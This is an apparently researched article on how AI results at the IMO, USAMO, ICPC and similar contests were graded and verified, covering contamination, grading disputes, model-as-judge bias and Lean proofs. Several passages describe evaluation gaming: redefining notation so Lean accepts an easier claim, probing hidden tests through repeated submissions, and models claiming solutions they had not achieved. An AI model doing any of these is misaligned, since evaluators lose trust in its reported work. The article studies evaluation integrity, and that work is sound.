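If a solver has memorised that the answer to the base-b question is 70, that is contamination, and the score should not count. A solver who has done dozens of divisibility problems can see at once that subtracting 9(b + 7) will simplify this one, but that comes from practice, which is not contamination and which human contestants depend on too. Evan Chen, an olympiad coach who blogs as vEnhance, has argued that it would be a bad idea to design olympiads so that nobody could train for them.

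However, a model can practise far more than a student. IFLScience's *Massive New Database of the Hardest Math Problems Is Now Open* describes MathNet, a public collection of more than 30,000 olympiad problems from 143 competitions in 47 countries. At an hour per problem and 40 hours a week, a student would need over 14 years to work through it.

Lemmata's post shows how far practice can take a model on AIME. After reading the models' answers to each problem, the blogger concluded that most questions needed one or two fairly standard ideas and a lot of care. One question disguised a circle and a line as equations in complex numbers. Even some weak models recognized both shapes, and Lemmata suspected that their training data contained many such disguises. All the models that solved a question about a rotated parabola used a long calculation that a geometric insight would have avoided. The last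 question needed a less obvious idea, and the models made no progress on it.

Training on many similar problems can also mislead a model when it meets a new one. A reader of the post, who had written physics questions for Humanity's Last Exam, described giving several models a problem in which three frictionless balls collide at once. The usual equations for energy and momentum aren't enough to solve it, because the solver must also use the directions in which the balls push each other. The models kept returning to the usual equations. The reader blamed the thousands of classroom collision problems in the models' training data, nearly all of which can be solved with those equations. This was in early 2025, and current models may well do better.

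The checks for copied answers don't detect practice, because a model that has practised a type of problem can still solve it when the numbers change. A better check is to compare problems that are equally hard for people but differ in how familiar their ideas or format are. MathArena has some evidence of this kind from Kangaroo, which it brought back as a test of visual reasoning, with each question presented as a single image. The questions are much easier for people than those on AIME, yet GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower on them, at 95%. *Beyond Benchmarks* suggests that models trained mainly on text turn pictures into words even when a person would just look at them.

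In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (2026), Bradford, a high-school student in New York, reports hearing people dismiss AI's contest results because the setters choose problems a keen pupil could solve with familiar techniques. Bradford disagrees, and the human results support that view. IMO contestants have generally trained hard in those techniques, but very few scored full marks in 2026. Choosing the right technique and carrying it through takes skill, even when every technique is old. A high score on a new contest paper is good evidence of that skill, but weaker evidence that a model can solve problems when no familiar technique works.

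### AI among the setters and contestants

AI has also begun to affect the supply of problems. According to IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings*, the International Committee received a report that nine of the 57 tasks proposed for the 2026 contest were low-quality and AI-generated. The minutes don't suggest that any of the nine reached the contest. They also mention continuing difficulty in finding good easy tasks.

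If setters accepted problems written by language models, "new" would be a less useful description of them. A language model may well produce variations on problems in its training data, and these would not be very new to other models trained on much the same text. A setter who tries out a draft on a commercial chatbot also sends the problem to an AI company before the contest, which could compromise its secrecy.

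Human scores in unsupervised contests are becoming less dependable. Bradford reports that the Repêchage, a take-home test that can lead to a place on Canada's IMO team, recently required a perfect score to advance, for the first time. The organisers discontinued it over fears of cheating. According to Bradford, scores at supervised contests have hardly changed so far, so they can still be used as a human baseline and to adjust for differences between years, as MathArena did with AIME.

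## The 2025 and 2026 Mathematical Olympiads: who checked the results

In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points at the IMO, the equivalent of four perfect solutions and one point short of gold. They worked under much easier conditions than the students. Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* quotes Google's description of the run, in which people translated the problems into formal mathematical language by hand, and the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days over the others. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, so software could check them. In 2025, Google and OpenAI both used language models that read the problems in their original wording and answered in ordinary prose, so people had to mark the proofs. The two companies used different markers.

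### July 2025, day by day

The 2025 olympiad took place on Australia's Sunshine Coast. GDN Online reported that it was the first at which the IMO worked officially with AI developers. According to Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's conduct that week, the companies that had chosen to cooperate met IMO representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce their results on 28 July or later. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a blog post, reproduces his account alongside statements from most of the people involved.

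The closing ceremony was on Saturday 19 July. At about six that evening, local time, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42. sragavan99 (2025) writes in *IMO 2025* that the announcement came within an hour of the students receiving their medals. The blogger, who had volunteered at the olympiad and helped to set and grade the problems, thought the students deserved the attention to themselves for much longer.

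OpenAI's Alexander Wei said the model worked through two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. It solved the first five problems and offered no solution to the sixth. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently, then agreed unanimously on every score. OpenAI put the proofs online. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) notes that 26 of the 630 human contestants scored higher. The result was self-announced, meaning the developer published the score and chose the markers.

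Google DeepMind followed on Monday 21 July with the same score on the same five problems. Its system, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, also worked within the students' time limit and without tools. Its solutions were marked differently, however. Google DeepMind (2025) stated that IMO coordinators had graded and certified them using the same criteria as for students. In the announcement, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and said the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

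At least two other companies had systems that wrote proofs in Lean. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported 30 points for its Seed-Prover, a silver-medal score, and said that the IMO had certified it. Harmonic, an American start-up, waited until 28 July to report Lean-checked solutions to five problems. Nobody has to check a Lean proof for gaps, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

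Two academics, Huang and Yang, reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on public sale, solved the first five problems when they had it repeatedly check and revise its own proofs. They checked the final solutions themselves. Their first set of prompts suggested induction for one problem and coordinate geometry for another, so they deserve part of the credit for those two solutions.

### Whether OpenAI broke a request

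Almost immediately, Samin accused OpenAI of putting publicity ahead of the students and going against the IMO's wishes. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wrote on Monday that his company had not announced its results on Friday out of respect for the IMO Board's original request. He said the Board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved.

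OpenAI's Noam Brown gave a different account. He said that OpenAI spoke to an IMO board member before publishing, that the board member asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it did. He also said that nobody asked OpenAI to wait longer, and that he was the only person at the company who had spoken to anyone at the IMO.

Brown also explained why OpenAI had not entered officially. About two months earlier, the IMO had emailed it an invitation to a formal version of the contest, in which systems would submit their proofs in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. Brown said the IMO never offered it a natural-language option. By July, however, IMO coordinators were marking Google's natural-language proofs. Samin quoted someone involved in the arrangements who thought OpenAI could have joined the 16 July meeting if it had told the IMO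 it was interested. Unless there had been a major miscommunication, this person thought, OpenAI had in effect chosen not to know what the other companies had agreed.

These accounts are easier to reconcile than the tone of the dispute suggests. Hassabis described a request to all labs, but the only specific date given, 28 July, was agreed at a meeting that OpenAI did not attend. If Brown is right, OpenAI followed the only request it received. That doesn't explain why it didn't ask what the other companies were doing before it publicised a result from a contest for school students. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* similarly concludes that OpenAI broke no agreement but failed to honour the competition properly and passed up a better chance of verification. The blogger was inclined to be lenient because a small team had done the work at the last minute.

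Google also published its results before 28 July. Hassabis said the IMO had since given it permission, and the timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement had made the original date hard to keep. sragavan99 described competitors rushing to announce their own results afterwards. Willison repeated a rumour, which he described as unconfirmed, that Google had been ready earlier and was only waiting for its publicity department. He corrected this after reading Hassabis's explanation.

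The delay mattered for checking as well as courtesy. If a company announces a score before outsiders have read the proofs, a correction a week later will reach far fewer people than the original headline. The risk was fairly small here because OpenAI claimed five perfect solutions and one blank, so outside readers could look for gaps in the published proofs without having to decide how many points a partial solution deserved. Several people who read some of the proofs found them complete, though oddly written.

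### What "official" grading meant in 2025

A second dispute was over whether the grading was official. The blogger sragavan99 called claims that AI solutions had been "officially graded" misrepresentations at best, arguing that consulting a couple of individual graders is very different from using a process endorsed by the people in charge of setting and marking the problems. At the dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of an AI company had brought laptops over to graders and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot.

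Another coordinator gave a similar account of the closing party and complained that no formal agreement or rules governed the AI companies' participation. Grading from a laptop at a party skips most of the usual coordination process, including the discussions with colleagues that keep marks consistent.

Neither coordinator named the company, which may have been Google or one of its competitors, so the story does not show that Google's own marks were decided at a dinner table. The IMO president also publicly confirmed Google's score, but not OpenAI's. Even if coordinators used "the same criteria" as for students, the process could have been shorter, and outsiders could not tell how many coordinators had read each proof or whether they had discussed the marks as they would for a student.

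A shorter process probably made little difference for these proofs. Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, was a coordinator for Problem 3 in 2025. According to *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025), he solved the problem himself before the marking began and then read about a hundred scripts. Someone with that preparation can recognise a complete solution quickly, but a partial solution is harder to mark because the marker must decide which steps earn points.

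Even perfect marking could check only the proofs. According to Scientific American, Dolinar said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods or whether the results were reproducible. His confirmation of Google's score therefore meant only that the solutions the IMO received deserved 35 points. OpenAI's three medallists could confirm much the same about OpenAI's solutions, but they were less independent and did not have the IMO's marking schemes.

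Google said it had given its model a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and included general hints and tips about IMO problems in its instructions. OpenAI said its model used no tools and did not retrieve reference material during the run. Tao thought companies should disclose details like these before a contest. Google's hints may have been harmless, since students also arrive with years of general advice from coaches. But a tip can range from "try small cases" to something that points at the solution of a particular problem, and the certificate did not distinguish between them.

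Outsiders couldn't settle such questions by repeating the experiment. OpenAI described its model as a research system and had no plans to release anything with the same mathematical ability for several months. Google planned to give a version of its model to selected testers, including mathematicians, before a wider release. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Axios that the contest model was very close to the main Gemini model already on offer (*Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025), but the two could still differ in the extra training and thinking time that Google had described.

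sragavan99 wanted an arbiter outside the companies to set the conditions and publish them. Chen congratulated the researchers and was impressed by the progress since 2024, but he thought that comparing people's medals with computers' medals was more distracting than helpful. He advised readers of his blog to try the problems and read the solutions instead of relying on headlines. That is good advice for a blog about olympiads. Most people who hear about an AI gold medal, however, cannot judge a proof for themselves and need to know whether somebody independent has done it for them.

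### The official entries of 2026

In 2026, more of the checking took place inside the contest. Students sat the two papers on 15 and 16 July, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts International Mathematical Olympiad* (2026). The IMO does not seem to have published its rules for AI entrants, but the companies' statements give a fair idea of them. AFP reported that the companies received the problems after the students' exam and had to meet a deadline. Xiaohongshu said in a statement carried by The Standard that people could not intervene during the run and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

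The most detailed account is NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which describes two sessions, each with the same four-and-a-half-hour time limit that students had. NVIDIA's system received the organisers' problem statements in LaTeX, a standard format for typing mathematics, and returned proofs in ordinary language. Official IMO graders marked all six proofs. If every company had the same time limit, the 2026 process was much stricter about time than Google's 2024 run, when some solutions took days.

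Three companies announced officially graded scores, with Huawei among the first. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), a Chinese news report from 21 July, says that the IMO had specially invited the company. It quotes Dolinar congratulating Huawei and confirming that its solutions had earned "a perfect score of 42 points". The social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) announced the same score. NVIDIA's system scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff.

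The three systems worked differently. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) reports that Huawei entered an agent optimised for contests, not a general-purpose model, and that the agent could call outside software for symbolic calculation and drawing geometric figures. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) describes Xiaohongshu's set-up based on the company's own statement. The table compares these accounts with NVIDIA's.

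| Company | Official score | What it ran | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 42 | A contest agent under the name of its assistant Xiaoyi (Celia in English) | Could call algebra and geometry software |
| Xiaohongshu | 42 | A branch of its dots3-note model in a custom harness | Used tools to evaluate and improve proofs |
| NVIDIA | 30 | Three versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model working together | None |

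If these descriptions are accurate, the official process allowed entrants to use software that students cannot. The three scores then share a marking standard and probably a time limit, but the test conditions were not the same. The scores of 42 and 30 alone don't show that Huawei's underlying model was better at mathematics than NVIDIA's, because some of the gap might come from the tools. The two perfect scores also don't show that Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's systems were equally good, since neither could score any higher.

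Van Weelie points out that Xiaohongshu's perfect score of 42 came from a branch of its dots3-note Preview model, run inside a specially built harness that generated proofs and then repeatedly criticised and improved them. Some reports credited the score to dots3-note Preview itself, which the company released in August. Anyone who downloads the public model does not have the system that the IMO graded and should not expect it to score 42.

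NVIDIA released much more. Moshkov and colleagues published the two specially trained versions of the model, the training data, the code for training and running the system, and the proofs they submitted. The third version was already public. Another group with enough hardware could rerun the system or search the training data for problems resembling those in the 2026 paper. This largely answers Dolinar's concern about reproducibility, but it was NVIDIA's choice and apparently not a condition of entry. NVIDIA also released the material after the contest, so it did not meet the IMO Grand Challenge's requirement that developers release a system before the first day.

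### What the official markers found

NVIDIA's result also shows why a developer's own estimate is a poor substitute for official marks. The system used language models to score its candidate proofs during the run, and the researchers later had a separate jury of models mark the proofs again. Both estimates were roughly 32 points, but the official graders gave 30.

The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6. NVIDIA's proofs received one point each on these two problems and full marks on the other four, for 28 points. The models had scored the incomplete proofs higher than the official graders did. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot, since both sets of judges made the same mistake. Adding more judges of the same kind might not correct it.

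Both totals were above the gold cutoff, so the two points did not change the medal. But NVIDIA's complete proofs earned only 28 points, one short of gold and the same score Google received in 2024. The medal therefore depended on how much partial credit the graders gave two failed attempts. In 2025, by contrast, neither company's 35 points included any partial credit.

NVIDIA also let the system keep running after the deadline. After nearly eight and a half hours, it produced a better attempt at Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave four points out of seven. That would have raised the total to 33, but the mathematicians did not have the official marking scheme, and Moshkov and colleagues label the figure unofficial.

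### Scores from outside the process

Many more systems attempted the 2026 problems without entering. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, and reported on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42. He concluded that the leading models were well beyond IMO mathematics. AFP did not report who had marked the proofs or what instructions Das had given the models, so the scores are hard to compare with Huawei's or Xiaohongshu's.

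*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a more careful test. The researchers ran five models on the six problems, using each provider's website, the provider's coding agent and their own harness, AutoFyn. A leading model that had not written the proof audited each answer, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The system received no marks while it was working, so it could not use them to revise its answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both the coding agent and AutoFyn.

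That makes the perfect scores of 2026 more credible evidence of what AI could do by then, because a third party obtained one with a model it had not built. That party's score is still not official. The human reviewers mainly checked another model's audits instead of marking from scratch, so they could have missed the same errors as the audits if they trusted them too much. NVIDIA's experience shows that different models can give matching grades that are still too generous.

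The marking standard also differed. The AutoFyn researchers gave seven points only for a complete argument and none if an essential step lacked a proof, which in this respect was stricter than the IMO. Under their standard, NVIDIA's two single points would almost certainly have become zeros, leaving it with 28 points and no gold. They also reported that the Chinese model GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its provider's coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. The second figure is above the human gold cutoff, but the students were marked under a different scheme that gave partial credit.

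*Magenta* (2026) tried to combine formal proof with human marking. Its system wrote an ordinary proof and a Lean version, and counted a problem as solved only if the Lean proof passed the software checks and a judge found that it covered the whole ordinary proof. The judge's check guards against a valid Lean proof of the wrong statement. The researchers then had OpenAI's coding agent Codex mark the solutions, and separately asked a former IMO medallist to mark them.

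Codex was supposed to use the official marking scheme, although IMO schemes are normally confidential. It also compared the answers with several public solutions, some from Art of Problem Solving, an online forum for mathematics contests, and some from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. One AI system was therefore judging another partly by using a third system's answers. The medallist was a more independent check, but used national predictions of the scores rather than the coordinators' final decisions.

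Outside tests are still useful. They can cover many more models than the IMO's coordinators have time to mark, and researchers can publish the proofs and repeat the runs. Independent experts should usually reach the same total as the IMO for a system that fully solves all six problems. Their marks are less reliable near a medal cutoff, where one point for a useful but unfinished idea can decide the result.

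### What the 2026 process left open

The new process addressed some of the complaints from 2025. Companies could officially submit proofs in ordinary language, an option Brown said OpenAI had never been offered. Organisers planned the marking in advance, so staff had less reason to carry laptops around a party. Releasing the problems after the students' exam and setting a deadline also gave entrants a common starting point.

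The delay before AI results were publicised improved only modestly in 2026. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that the olympiad ended on Monday 20 July. Huawei's result was in the news the following evening and Xiaohongshu's by Wednesday morning. The students had about a day before AI results were in the news, compared with less than an hour in 2025. But the companies at the 2025 meeting had originally agreed to wait nine days after the closing ceremony. Either the IMO asked for a shorter delay in 2026, or it had stopped trying to hold companies to a long one.

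The bigger gap in the checking is what happened inside each company during the run. The ban on human intervention is useful, but it is unclear how the IMO enforced it or whether anyone outside the companies watched. Dolinar's congratulations to Huawei, like his statement about Google a year earlier, confirmed the score of the solutions but not how the system had produced them. There is also no sign that the IMO limited computing power or the number of attempts, and it evidently accepted systems with tools and one without.

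Publishing the rules would be an easy improvement. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence shows that a contest can set out registration dates, time limits and permitted human help in advance. If the IMO had a similar document, readers could at least tell which differences between Huawei, Xiaohongshu and NVIDIA the organisers had allowed, and which they might not have known about.

The lack of a complete list of entrants may matter even more. In its closing notice, the IMO (2026) congratulates the students and thanks the coordinators but does not mention AI systems, and it does not appear to have published a separate table of AI scores. Neither OpenAI nor Google seems to have announced an officially graded result in 2026, so the public cannot tell whether they stayed out or entered without announcing their results. An unannounced entry may be unlikely given how well OpenAI's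 models did in outside tests, but only the IMO could rule it out.

A list would also help with less famous companies. Readers can't tell from three announced scores, all at gold level, how many systems failed to reach gold. Tao had warned about this kind of silent withdrawal. One of the 2025 coordinators had made the related complaint that when a student scores zero on an IMO problem, the IMO publishes the zero. Companies could apparently still choose whether to disclose their own zeros.

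## How proofs are marked and how far markers agree

The IMO's coordinators have to mark the work of more than 600 contestants, written in many languages, to the same standard. Evan Chen, who coordinated Problem 5 in 2024 and Problem 3 in 2025, explains the process on his blog, vEnhance.

### From marking scheme to agreed score

The coordinators start work before they see any scripts. Each problem has its own team, and every member first tries to solve it. The team then writes a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points in an unfinished solution. Chen's 2024 problem was about Turbo, a snail that has to cross a grid of hidden monsters in as few attempts as possible. The first draft of its marking scheme took almost a full day. The team proved that every optimal strategy fits one narrow pattern, so it could plan for solutions it had not yet seen. The scheme had eleven items, but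 for almost all scripts only two mattered. Each gave one point for the main idea in one of the solution's two cases.

Coordinators and national team leaders then read the scripts separately and meet by appointment to agree the scores. The leader translates where necessary and makes the best honest case for the student. The coordinators, who normally work in pairs, try to give the same work the same mark whichever country it comes from. Chen found the meetings friendly and spent many of them explaining exactly what the two one-point items covered. If a meeting ends without agreement, the dispute can go to the full jury of team leaders, but none did in 2024.

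Even a careful marking scheme misses some cases. In 2025 Chen's team argued at length over a deduction that he thinks never appeared in a script, but it had not planned for students whose construction had a single wrong value, or whose final answer was slightly too low because of a fixable slip. Small differences in wording also mattered, such as whether a student had proved a claim for all odd primes or only for sufficiently large ones. The scheme was so strict that Chen several times had to ask the head of his team to come over and confirm this to a leader.

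### What an outside marker can know

Without the marking scheme, an expert can still be sure of a 7 or a 0, but the marks in between depend on decisions the coordinators made in private. For example, a Turbo script containing only the idea for the easier case earned one point. An outsider might reasonably have given it zero because the student was still far from a solution, or two or three points for dealing with one of the two cases.

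Outsiders probably mark too generously more often than too harshly. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* notes that the IMO gives partial credit sparingly and that a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. Most scripts for the Turbo problem scored 0, 1 or 7, so a strict outsider could have marked them fairly well without the scheme.

Experts who share a marking scheme still disagree about partial credit. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) produced 48 flawed solutions by planting errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems. Two experts gave the same mark to 58% of them, and marks within one point of each other to 85%. In an earlier study cited in the paper, markers who only had to judge proofs right or wrong agreed about 90% of the time. The two studies' figures aren't strictly comparable,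 since the scripts were different and a scale with eight possible marks leaves more room to disagree.

### From near zero to near full marks

In the spring of 2025, when the best models already matched top students on final-answer contests, expert marking changed assessments of what AI could do. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models for full proofs of the six 2025 USAMO problems and gave each model four attempts per problem. Their four markers had all been in a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. The markers practised on three problems from 2024, and two of them marked each solution, as at the IMO. The researchers wrote the marking schemes using solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forum.

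Only four models averaged more than 2 points out of 42. The best, a version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the exam, averaged 12.6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had scored 86.7% on that year's AIME, averaged 0.9. Only one of the 168 solutions written by the seven weakest models earned full marks.

The markers found faults that a final-answer test would have missed. Models called crucial steps trivial, or assumed that a pattern in small cases would always hold. On one problem, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the condition, then gave the single number 2 as its answer. Petrov and colleagues blamed training that rewards models for putting one final answer in a box. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, so these claims did not help identify correct solutions.

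Publicly available models again scored poorly at the 2025 IMO, where Balunovic and colleagues found that none reached 40%. Unreleased systems from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 of 42 points (83%). Those points came from five complete proofs, so a difference in marking can't explain the gap.

By the following spring, the best public models could write the proofs too. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, or about 40 points out of 42. On the same exam, *Beyond Benchmarks* reports 74.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. MathArena had changed its marking method by then, but official markers had already seen a similar improvement. At the 2025 Putnam, they marked a DeepSeek system by the same scheme as the students and gave it 86%, which would have put it among the top three human entrants.

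The trend is much clearer than any one model's score. For the Google DeepMind paper *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Luong, Hwang and colleagues also had experts mark proofs for the 2025 USAMO problems. OpenAI's o3 earned the equivalent of 22 points, compared with 9.1 from Petrov's markers. The same version of DeepSeek-R1 that had come top with 12.6 points earned none. The two groups marked different attempts, and Google apparently used only one attempt per problem, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the marking.

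### Language models as markers

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Petrov and colleagues gave three models their marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked script. Two of the three gave far too many points. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, about 22 times the score from human markers. It also ranked QwQ first of the 11 models, although human markers gave QwQ only 1.2 points. The researchers suspected that QwQ's simpler attempts were easier for a model to follow.

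The third, o4-mini, gave scores closer to the human markers' overall but was biased towards OpenAI's models. Human markers gave similar scores to OpenAI's o1-pro (1.2 points) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 (1.5), whereas o4-mini gave o1-pro 12.8 and Claude 3.7 only 2.0.

MathArena designed its 2026 procedure to reduce such biases. One model rewrote every proof in a standard style. Then GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each marked the rewritten proofs, using code to check calculations. If their marks for a proof were close, the lowest counted, because model judges tend to be generous. Otherwise each judge read all three assessments and marked the proof again, and the lowest new mark counted. People then reviewed every solution and changed very little. The table compares human and model marks for the same solutions, out of 42.

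| Solutions by | Exam | Human mark | Model marker | Model's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | USAMO 2025 | 0.9 | o3-mini | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | USAMO 2025 | 1.5 | o4-mini | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | USAMO 2026 | 19.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | USAMO 2026 | 19.7 | GPT-5.4 | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | USAMO 2026 | 19.7 | All three judges | 19.5 |
| NVIDIA's system | IMO 2026 | 30 | NVIDIA's own models | About 32 |

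Gemini alone would have given Claude Opus 4.6 eight points too many, while GPT-5.4 alone did as well as the full jury. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the wording of the marking scheme also mattered more than the team had expected. Gemini wrote the first drafts, and people had to revise most of them heavily. Some drafts ruled out minor variations on valid approaches. Even after these revisions, small phrasing problems misled the judges and caused many of their disagreements with people.

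The close match between the jury and the human reviewers probably overstates how reliable the jury was, because the reviewers read its explanations as they worked. On the two geometry problems, where many solutions ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every error, so a mistake that all three models missed would not have lowered the final score.

Luong and colleagues tested models as markers on 1,000 solutions that experts had already marked. The models saw only the problem and the solution, and sorted each solution into one of four groups: 7 points, 4 to 6, 1 to 3, or 0. The groups were about equal in size, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The best model, o3, was right 54% of the time. The same team's automatic checker for final answers, which are far easier to check, was right almost 99% of the time.

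Yet the team's automatic proof marker seemed much better. Across 14 public models, its average scores on 30 hard problems had a correlation of 0.93 with the human averages, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It had the advantage of a reference solution and marking guidelines, and averaging over 30 problems cancels out many errors. Errors are less likely to cancel on an IMO paper, which has only six problems. Correlation also doesn't detect consistent generosity, because a marker that gave every model two points too many could still have a correlation of 1.

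Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement on individual solutions using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights disagreements by the square of the gap between marks, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. The two experts scored 0.76 against each other. Models scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and at most 0.53 without them, when they also had to work out a solution themselves.

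Most of the wrong marks were too high. Of four models that the researchers compared in detail, three gave too many points even with the marking scheme, by averages of 1.4 to 2.2 per solution, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. Each of these marks was the most common of 16 attempts, so repetition had not removed the bias. A more elaborate method, in which the model argued for every possible mark from 0 to 7 before choosing one, cut Gemini 3 Pro's average excess from 1.4 points to 0.3. But the best agreement with this method was 0.66, well below the experts' level of agreement.

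The researchers deliberately made the test hard by hiding subtle errors in otherwise correct solutions, so models may do better on the more obvious mistakes in ordinary scripts. NVIDIA's 2026 IMO entry is a more natural test because official graders marked the same proofs.

Moshkov and colleagues had two versions of NVIDIA's model each assess every candidate proof eight times. Each assessment gave 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or 0 for one with serious errors. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 scores were 1. It estimated its total by adding the highest average score for each problem and scaling the sum to 42 points, which gave about 32, two points above the official total.

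The whole gap came from the attempts at Problems 3 and 6, to which the models gave about four points and the official graders gave two. The scaling may have contributed, since it turns an average of 0.5 into 3.5 points, a generous mark by IMO standards. But the separate jury of models also overvalued these two attempts, which is consistent with the researchers' suspicion that the models share a blind spot. The models recognised the complete proofs but gave the incomplete ones too much credit, much as a human marker without the official marking scheme might.

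### Formal proof as an alternative

Lean checks that a proof has no gaps, but not that the formal statement matches the original problem. For example, if a translator accidentally writes contradictory conditions, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

The translation can also change how hard a problem is. On 16 July 2025, Joseph Myers, the IMO coordinator, posted unofficial Lean versions of that year's problems. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) argued that companies reporting Lean results should all use the same version, either his or one they had publicly agreed on, and that those that didn't deserved criticism for avoiding comparison. Another forum member wondered whether Problem 1 would be easier to solve if its translation used whole numbers instead of points in the plane.

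The five non-geometry problems also asked contestants to find something, such as the smallest possible constant, and prove it was right. Myers left both the answer and the proof blank. Many Lean benchmarks fill in the answer beforehand, which makes the task easier than the one students face. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof had to find the answers itself. According to a member of the forum, it tried to prove or disprove a list of candidates from Gemini and could usually reject the wrong ones quickly.

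*Magenta* uses a language model to compare each Lean statement with the original problem and reject it if a condition is missing, a number has changed or an added assumption makes the problem trivial. The researchers call the result a "soft certificate" because the model may misjudge the translation, even though the Lean proof itself is certain. Still, a person can check a short statement much faster than a long proof.

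A system can also cheat by redefining familiar notation so that Lean accepts an easier claim. For its Lean test on research problems, MathArena restores the original statement before checking the proof and runs software that looks for such changes.

Lean gives no partial credit. It rejects a proof that is missing one small lemma, whereas a coordinator might give the same argument six points. ByteDance's 30 points for its Lean-based system in 2025 must have included some partial credit from people, because 30 is not a multiple of seven. Relying on Lean alone would also make comparison with students harder. The gold cutoff in 2026 was 29 points, so a student could win gold with four complete solutions and one point on another problem, while a system marked only by Lean would have needed five complete solutions.

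## Programming contests: ICPC, IOI, AtCoder and Codeforces

Programming contests avoid most disagreements over partial credit because hidden tests determine the result and the rules fix in advance what each subtask is worth. Markers can't interpret the same answer differently, and a persuasive but incomplete argument gets no extra points.

The judging system checks only the programs submitted to it. Its verdict doesn't show how many other programs the entrant discarded, how much hardware it used or whether an engineer stepped in. AI systems have now beaten the best human contestants on ICPC, IOI and AtCoder problems, but the conditions under which they did so are harder to check than their scores.

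| Contest | Developer | AI result | Best human result | Outside supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 | ICPC oversight, extent unclear |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 | Remote run under ICPC's guidance |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | Sixth place | Five students ahead | None (honour system) |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA | 535.4 of 600 | 498.27 | None |
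| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 | OpenAI | Second place | First place | Public exhibition match |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | OpenAI | First place | Second place | Public exhibition match |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points | Public exhibition match |

### Twelve out of twelve at the ICPC

At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, held in Baku on 4 September, the best university team solved 11 of the 12 problems, while an OpenAI system solved all 12. OpenAI said its system received the same PDF as the students, had the same five hours and submitted its programs to an official ICPC judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*.

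According to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), the system used GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model to write programs, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. Both models could run code to test their programs but had no internet access. OpenAI had not trained either model specifically for the ICPC. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, each on the first submission, and the experimental model solved the hardest problem on the ninth submission.

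The eight rejected submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes, but these only break ties, so they would not have cost OpenAI first place.

Repeated submissions can do more harm if an entrant uses them to learn what the hidden tests contain. Suppose a program runs forever if the hidden input has more than 1,000 numbers and prints nonsense otherwise. The judge rejects it either way, but the entrant can tell from the reason given ("time limit exceeded" or "wrong answer") whether the input has more than 1,000 numbers. With enough submissions, an entrant could learn to recognise particular tests and write special code for them.

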